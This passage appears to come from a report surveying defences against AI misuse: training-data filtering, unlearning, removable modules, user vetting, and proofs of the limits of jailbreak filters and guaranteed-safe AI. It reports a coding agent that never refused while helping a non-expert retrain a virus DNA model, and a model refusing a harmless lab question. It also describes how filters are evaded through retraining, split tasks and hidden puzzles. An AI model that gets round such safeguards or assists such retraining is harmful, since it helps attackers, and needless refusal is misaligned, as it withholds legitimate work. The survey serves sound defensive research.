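### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model by removing the relevant text before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on the same collection with hazardous biology removed.

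The filter has two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the collection. A small classifier then checked the rest to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones that used the same terms. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

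The group also tried removing every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter catches 98% of the documents it targets, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are ones it should remove.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the group kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the researchers present each option separately and check which one the model gives the highest probability. The filtered models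 did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

These models were weak. The group stopped improving even the unfiltered one once it got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Filtering had a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to chance. If an unfiltered model scored 55% on four-option questions, for example, a filtered one would score about 45%.

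Filtering whole documents also misses facts scattered through other text. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases, and the training software replaced them with a placeholder. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation.

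Token filtering left most other subjects intact, with a slight loss in biology. It also made refusals easier to teach. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did not distinguish well between medical questions and ordinary requests.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 have more than a thousand times as many.

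### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards in the same tests. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the defence that Nasr and colleagues later broke on every request. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they may unintentionally remove a safeguard that fails this test.

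However, an attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. The 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the model's original training text.

That price doesn't include the documents or the skill an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of documents on hazardous biology, which its owners share only with registered researchers. An attacker might have to find the right papers without knowing enough biology to recognise them, in which case collecting the data could be harder than paying for the chips.

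### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, an approach called unlearning. A leading method, RMU, trains the model to produce scrambled internal activations on hazardous text and its usual activations on other text.

Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering. At first the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But when they fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the unlearned one improved steeply within a few steps, while the filtered ones improved gradually. A model can't learn a subject that quickly, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, and RMU had only interfered with its use. Shilov and colleagues list other ways researchers have recovered unlearned knowledge, including jailbreaks, rephrased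 questions and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

The table shows how much more fine-tuning text it took to restore a filtered model than one treated with RMU.

| Study | Method | Text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Documents removed | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Tokens read but not learned from | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Tokens hidden | 13 times |
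| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Biology articles removed | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | Related subjects removed as well | 7 times |

Filtering performed better in every comparison, but the advantage of removing documents was 1.5 times in one study and about seven times in the other. The models, subjects and settings differed, so a developer can't use any of these figures to estimate how much protection its own filter would give.

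### Models of viral proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, whose developers typically release the weights. A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. It can help design medicines but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing their weights.

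Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on collections without viral proteins. They tested how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein and rank the effects of mutations.

From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at ranking mutations of viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models were best at those. The filter lowered the score for retroviruses by 0.342, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but lowered it by only 0.018 for the influenza family, which can cause pandemics.

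Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and roughly $15 for one about a fifth of its size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times the size of the largest would cost $5,000 to $8,000. That estimate extrapolates a long way from a few models, each trained only once, and Maiwald and colleagues measured scientific abilities rather than the power to cause harm.

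The attacker may not need much skill. Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a person without biological expertise used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to retrain Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses in a single weekend. Claude Code never refused. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that such retraining restores some of Evo 2's missing abilities.

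Maiwald and colleagues did find one reason to restrict data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so data on one family didn't readily substitute for data on another. Keeping newly collected sequences private could therefore limit what a model learns about new viruses, but it can't help with the large amount of viral data already public.

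### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, applied filtering to a much larger model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, belongs to a class of open-weight models with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

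*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but a hacker can often try again or move to another target.

Hacking is hard to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming. Finding a flaw means working out what code does and where it goes wrong, which is also how programmers fix their own mistakes. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding ability, and much of its hacking ability came with that.

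Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would raise the upper limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. A model that scores 81% could meet that aim as long as closed models are better. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A model that meets Moonshot's aim can still be unsafe, since even one that trails the leaders by a few months can help many attackers who had nothing as good before.

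### Putting an ability in a part that can be removed

Filtering the training data withholds the same knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second model on the full data for the researchers, but large training runs are expensive. Several groups have instead tried to confine an ability to one part of the network, which the developer can switch off for most users.

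Shilov and colleagues reserve some of the weights for a hazardous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with no clear label trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

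Shilov and colleagues' method is less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. With their method, an unlabelled hazardous document still mostly changes the reserved weights, because those weights have already begun to specialise in the subject. They tested this by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology, the model kept more of its other knowledge than filtered models did, but it needed about 6% more computation to train. Recovering the biology took 92 million tokens, as many as with the stricter filter.

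Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate module for each sensitive subject. In each layer of the network, the output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of activations entering the layer. E₁ is the core block, which is always on, so m₁ equals 1. The other E's are the modules, and each remaining m is a switch set to 1 or 0. When the model trains on virology, the text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. During general training, the software occasionally turns on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

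Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so one training run can serve 16 kinds of customer. The group tested the idea on children's stories, with some topics assigned to modules. They measured ability as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. Topics whose module was on scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. One topic scored 0.61 with its module off and 0.65 in a filtered model. The score stayed this high with the module off probably because children's stories have so much in common.

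They then trained a larger model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and again got results close to those of filtering. Among models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models showed a greater loss of the removed abilities. They tried to restore those abilities with only about half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed abilities.

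Many large models already have parts that could serve as modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts and keeps the router sending hazardous text to them during later training, so the knowledge doesn't spread. The developer then deletes those experts from the public version and keeps the complete model for authorised users.

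Anthropic's current arrangement is weaker in principle than keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate module, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. If Fable ran with a virology module switched off, a jailbreak could extract only the virology that had leaked into the core. Of the published ideas, this modular design comes closest to security by design against a hostile user, though nobody has shown that the leakage is small enough in a model as capable as Fable.

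### Deciding who may use the full model

Vetting lets a system check whether a user has permission, which a classifier can't do. A developer can ask for proof of identity, run a programme for trusted users, or limit a model to selected partners, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Someone still has to decide what each group may ask. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio divides 542 test questions into three levels of risk. It thinks developers should restrict the most dangerous topics, open potentially risky ones to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about the rest of biology. Under such a scheme, vetting matters mainly for the middle level.

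O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for hosted models, in which the developer trains a model without sensitive knowledge and connects it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. Ordinary software can control access to the database, as it does with secret files.

A vetted user can still be dangerous. An identity check shows who someone is and perhaps where they work, but a working scientist may have bad intentions, and a thief may use an honest scientist's account. Checks can also be hard to do at scale, as Anthropic found when it had to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5. A careful programme will probably turn away some independent researchers and small laboratories that can't easily prove their credentials.

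For users nobody has vetted, a system can route risky requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did with almost every biology question when it launched Fable 5. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake then gets a worse answer instead of no answer. An attacker who jailbreaks the weaker model can extract less from it, and Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks also degrade weaker models' answers more. But a classifier usually decides where each request goes, and an attacker who fools it reaches the stronger model.

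Restrictions on one model lose much of their value when people can get the same answers from another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes a question about a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and an expert in the method scored each answer 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was one harmless question with one grader, so it mainly shows why an honest researcher would switch models. An attacker could switch just as easily if the open-weight models were equally good at dangerous questions.

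Keeping a specialised tool private may also become less effective. Some developers publish a paper about a biological model but withhold the model, or describe only part of its method. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information, and warns that if they can, this could undermine the safeguards on the originals.

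### Supplying the missing facts

A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

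The group points out that a person who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is true of a single fact, but an agent that reads fifty papers and works out how their results fit together would add much more, and filtering would not stop it if the papers are available.

A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. Maiwald and colleagues found limited evidence of this when they fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. A general model that can plan research and run calculations has more ways to work out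 missing knowledge than a protein model.

If a hosted model was trained on filtered data, an attacker has to put the missing dangerous facts into the conversation, where a safeguard classifier can screen them. With a fully informed model, the attacker can keep the question vague and let the model provide the details. Filtering could therefore make attacks easier for a classifier to detect, although nobody has measured by how much. The attacker also usually can't retrain a hosted model, unless the developer sells fine-tuning or someone steals the weights.

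The leading companies don't appear to rely on keeping dangerous knowledge out of their models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what it removed or how well this worked. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest flagship highly capable in biology, so the knowledge was in its weights. With the outer classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer classifiers had made up for a lapse in the model's own training.

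### Open weights and the choice of subject

Filtering the training data and removing modules are among the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded model. They have to be right at release because a developer can't recall published weights, and correcting a mistake is expensive because it may require repeating the pretraining. Filtering therefore suits subjects whose dangerous parts experts can list years ahead, while a classifier for a hosted model suits dangers that change quickly, since it can be retrained in weeks.

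Filtering training data works best on specialised knowledge that has its own vocabulary, rarely appears in ordinary text, is hard to gather, and has few legitimate users, whom the developer can serve separately. Methods for making a virus more dangerous meet most of these conditions. Much of nuclear and chemical weapons work probably does too, although Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering it would make the model slightly worse at neighbouring sciences. Even for these subjects, filtering an open-weight model mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill to retrain it.

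Hacking meets few of the conditions, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Abusive language is also a poor candidate, because earlier studies cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity, and so harder to teach to avoid it. Fraud may be the least suitable subject, since a model that can write a convincing letter from a bank already has most of what fraud requires.

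## What can be proved for and against a secure model

Experiments can show that an attack works but not that no attack exists, so researchers have looked for proofs. Some have proved that certain safeguards must fail, while others want to build systems with a mathematical guarantee. Each proof applies only as far as its simplified picture of the model and the attacker is accurate.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

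A model learns from text by all kinds of people, including some who would gladly help with a crime. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved source and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the badly behaved and well-behaved sources would give it, and α is the weight of the bad source before the user has written anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights, because text typical of the bad source makes the model continue more like that source:

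odds of the bad source = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

If α is one in a million, the natural logarithm of the odds starts at −13.8. If each sentence of the prompt adds 0.5, about 28 sentences bring it to zero, or even odds. Cutting α tenfold lowers the starting point by only 2.3, so the attacker needs about five more sentences. Cutting α a millionfold only doubles the prompt, to about 55 sentences.

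A patch that only makes harmful answers rarer therefore helps the developer little. Reducing the effect of each sentence in the prompt would help more, since halving that effect doubles the length of prompt an attacker needs. Safety training may instead increase the effect, though the group leaves this as a conjecture. In its tests on Meta's Llama 2 models, each sentence shifted the odds about five times as much (on a logarithmic scale) in a safety-trained model as in one with only pretraining.

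The real figures were worse for the developer than those in the example. Wolf and colleagues estimated that each added sentence raised the log-odds by between 5 and 20, from a starting point between −18 and −30. At those values an attacker needs between one and six sentences, and a 13-billion-parameter model began to misbehave after about three. A protective system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. However, they tested mild behaviours, such as being disagreeable. They also couldn't isolate the bad source inside the model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

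The result depends on every sentence continuing to shift the odds. If the first sentence added 0.5 and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 1, far short of 13.8. The theorem also covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer. The bad source can't supply facts that the model never learned, which is a reason to filter the training data.

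In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make a related argument about training that changes how likely an output is without making it impossible. When they put increasingly strong filters around several models, the rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence because they identified harm by keywords, which can also appear in refusals.

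### Harmful tasks made of harmless questions

A filter can also fail when no single answer is harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and combine the answers. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also need. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't determine what the user will do with the parts.

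Limiting the form of a model's answers can't by itself keep information secret. Even if a model can give only two answers, such as yes and no, each answer can reveal one bit of a forbidden text, provided the model will answer any question about it. Extracting a text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions, though a real developer would probably notice them long before the last one.

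The group acknowledges that the attacker has to know how the parts fit together. This requirement protects best against the novices Anthropic worries about and least against an expert who is stuck on one step. But a novice may get some help with the planning from another model.

Glukhov and colleagues also use a 1953 theorem by the logician Henry Rice. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into malware and harmless software. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but malware is also hard to recognise in practice.

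Their other proof assumes that the model can encode its output in any way the user asks and that the filter doesn't know the code. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in disguise, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. But the group notes that this strict result doesn't cover filters that also examine the user's request. Anthropic changed its classifier to examine the question along with the answer.

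A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much a series of permitted answers improves an attacker's chance of answering a forbidden question. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange and q is the confidence afterwards, the leak is

q × log(q/p)

An attacker whose confidence goes from 25% to 90% gains 0.9 × log 3.6, or about 1.15. A developer could limit the expected leak by withholding answers at random, and more often when an answer might reveal more. But the group proves that any such limit also makes the model less useful to honest users, because they need some of the same facts.

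Monitoring a user's requests over time can help, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that it can't reliably stop persistent attackers while rarely blocking legitimate requests, unless developers have trustworthy identities or similar extra evidence. This gives developers another reason to vet users. Glukhov and colleagues had already recommended access control in 2023, arguing that better classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

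### Filters weaker than the model

To keep costs down, developers usually have a filter do much less computation than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this gap can make the filter fail. They use time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take little work to lock but a fixed, larger amount of work to open. In one design, the reader has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. Cryptographers believe that nobody can find a shortcut without knowing the large number's prime factors, and that adding more computers doesn't speed up the work.

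Ball and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and a set of harmful prompts for it, that defeats every filter significantly faster than the model. Each harmful prompt contains an instruction locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Blocking unreadable text would not solve this, because the puzzle is hidden in the word choice of an innocent-looking prompt.

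The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Like most assumptions in cryptography, this has not been proved. Two other results use weaker assumptions to show that an attacker can get past any filter that runs in a practical amount of time. But they require the model either to share a secret with the attacker or to have a public key that the attacker uses, so someone must have built or trained the model to support the attack.

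Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is a 2016 theft in which someone used such a weakness to steal more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT has this weakness.

The group also proves that a filter on the model's answers can fail when the harm is hard to recognise, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Plain instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise. The theorems don't cover filters that use the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does, and the group concludes that a developer can't achieve safety without access to the model's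 internals.

In *The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026), Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They prove that no such defence can have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every rewritten prompt is safe. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 2 by how harmful the response would be, and only those below 1 are safe, the defence leaves 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 unchanged. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave 1 unchanged, which is not safe.

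This failure is slight, because the prompt is exactly at the limit. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, the group needs further assumptions, mainly that harm rises steeply near the limit. A classifier that blocks prompts avoids the problem, because it can accept one prompt and reject a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues list such classifiers, output filters, safety training and human review among the defences their theorem doesn't cover. They checked the theory with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The check makes a logical mistake very unlikely, but it can't show that the theorem's conditions hold for a real product.

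### Attacks that exist but are hard to find

Every password has a correct guess, but that isn't considered a flaw, because finding it can be impractical. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine trying a trillion a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Similarly, a jailbreak that certainly exists might take too much time or money to find. Developers therefore learn more about the danger from what published attacks required, which ranges from $58 to many hours of expert work, than from a proof that some attack exists.

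This reply is limited. A key is hard to guess because of how people choose it, but nobody has shown that jailbreaks must be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues' proof also includes a method for constructing the harmful prompt, and that method worked on an open-weight model with a substitute for the bad source.

Some of these limits also apply to carefully designed systems. CaMeL's enforced policies avoid one, the difficulty of judging meaning, by checking where data came from. But a system that answers harmless questions from strangers can't avoid the problem of split tasks, however well designed it is. And any external guard that judges danger with much less computation than the model uses may be vulnerable to Ball and colleagues' attack.

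### Guarantees against a limited attacker

Some guarantees already exist against jailbreaks that change a prompt in limited ways. SmoothLLM, the first defence with such a guarantee, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and combines the model's responses. It relies on a tuned string of characters no longer working when some of them change. If each altered copy independently had a 10% chance of still working, the chance that at least three out of five would work would be under 1%.

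The original guarantee depends on the assumption that changing a certain number of characters always stops the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability, which makes the guarantee weaker but more believable. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method that removes parts of the user's text. On Llama 3, this method cut the success rate of attacks built by computer search from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

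A jailbreak in ordinary prose can survive many small changes, since a reader still understands a story with a few missing words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that these guarantees depend on where the harmful text is and how easily it breaks. A guarantee gives no protection against an attack that doesn't meet those conditions, so the developer can prove security only against the kinds of change it covers.

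### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a much broader kind of guarantee, with powerful AI meeting standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 paper by Williams-King and colleagues that calls for formal methods. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues cites a figure that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

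Their proposed system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took an action.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the AI or its output against the other two, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road and other vehicles, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision. The car carries out a manoeuvre only if the verifier can establish that it stays within the limit. The AI that proposed the manoeuvre can remain a black box, since the guarantee comes from checking its proposal. This also suggests an answer to Rice's theorem, because a checker doesn't have to classify every program correctly if it may reject the ones it can't verify. Like Rust's compiler, such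 a checker will reject some harmless programs.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality at least 0.999ⁿ of the time over n steps. This lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

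"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models from none at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. It also ranks safety specifications, on a scale from 0 to 7. Rules in plain language that an AI system interprets are at level 2, and Anthropic's constitution for its classifiers seems to belong there. Formal rules for limited properties, such as CaMeL's policies, are closer to level 3. A level 7 specification would contain everything that people want in every situation.

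The group concedes that a chatbot is one of the hardest cases. Whether advice harms someone can depend on almost any fact about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but a verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

### Bounding the probability of harm before acting

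*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that doesn't need one correct world model. The system weighs many theories of the world by how well each fits the data. Before an AI acts, it estimates the risk under the theories that are both plausible and pessimistic, and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

Suppose three theories remain after the system has seen the data.

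| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is about 2.6%, which would be far too low if C were true. The group's simplest method multiplies each theory's plausibility by its predicted harm, picks the theory with the highest result, here C, and uses its prediction of 40% as the upper limit. The group proves that with enough data this method never underestimates the true risk, as long as the true theory is among those considered and the data keep coming from the same source in the same way.

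Real conditions change, so another of their methods uses a cut-off. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible, then divides each theory's plausibility by the combined plausibility of that theory and those ranked above it. It keeps the theory if the result reaches the cut-off. A cut-off of 10% drops C and gives an upper limit of 2%, while a cut-off of 1% keeps C and gives 40%. For the limit to hold with 95% probability, the cut-off must be below 5% of the plausibility the true theory had at the start. If all three theories were equally plausible at first, the cut-off must be below about 1.7%, so the system has to keep C.

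More theories make the system more cautious. The group's experiment was a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain size caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories, so a 95% guarantee needed a cut-off below about 0.005%. With very low cut-offs, the system rejected almost every action. With moderate cut-offs, it did about as well as simply averaging the theories, and in some settings it had more explosions and earned less.

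Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before the method can guard a real AI. These include avoiding excessive caution, calculating quickly, and turning an ordinary-language definition of harm into probabilities. A practical system would use a neural network to estimate the risk, and the AI proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in that estimate. A jailbreak could then target the estimator, as jailbreaks target safeguard classifiers today.

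The programme has since grown. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, and he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate risks without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is to guard other systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they learn, build world models that a computer can formally check. The paper is a research plan, but it cites earlier work in which agents learned models whose error could be measured.

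Ball and colleagues object to using a Scientist AI as a guard. If the guard is weaker than the system it guards, their theorems show that it can't be relied on to catch every harmful prompt. If the guard is equally capable, they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system. A developer might answer that the guard only predicts, while customers want an AI that acts. But the developer would then have to run two powerful systems instead of one.

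### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4, the small core of an operating system, is an example of what a proof can achieve in software. It controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory, and closely resembles the security kernel that Schell wanted in the 1970s. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C did exactly what a formal specification required.

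The proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and every other way the C code could depart from the specification. It covers all inputs, which no amount of red teaming could do, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

The original proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof doesn't cover information that leaks through the time an operation takes, and it can't show that the specification is what users need. Programs that run on seL4 can still contain mistakes, although the kernel can keep those mistakes from affecting other programs.

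The seL4 kernel could prevent an AI agent from opening files outside its own area, even if a prompt injection had completely fooled it. The agent could still write instructions for a weapon, because the kernel controls access to memory, not the meaning of text. A proof like seL4's for CaMeL's interpreter might have revealed the leak that Garby and colleagues found in its tracking of secrets, if the specification covered that kind of leak.

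### Cheaper proofs and the definition of harm

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. The seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for each line of C, and took around 20 person-years, including tool development. Williams-King and colleagues describe formal verification as highly challenging and name memory-safe languages as the alternative.

AI is reducing the work that verification takes. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that advances in automated theorem proving could make verification much easier, and AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checking program accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

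Verifying software differs from proving a mathematical theorem because someone first has to write an exact specification of what the program should do. Still, the effort of proof is becoming a much weaker reason to leave critical software unverified. Developers could aim for proofs of the code that controls an agent's permissions, tracks its data or keeps a dangerous module switched off, since people can state the requirements for each exactly.

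Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help much with harmful answers, because a verifier can't prove that a response is safe until someone has defined "safe". A developer could define a narrower property, such as that a system never outputs any sequence on a list of dangerous genes. A proof could establish that property exactly, but an attacker could ask for the same information as a description or in a code. A rule broad enough to cover every useful hint would require judging meaning and intent, and would probably block a lot of legitimate biology.

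The objection about harm is therefore strongest for chatbots and much weaker for agents. A company doesn't have to define harm to require that no payment go to an unapproved account. For dangerous knowledge, the most promising exact requirements are about who can access the full model and which parts of it are switched on. Proving that a switch works wouldn't prove that the rest of the model lacks the knowledge, so developers would still have to test for it.

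### Safety cases

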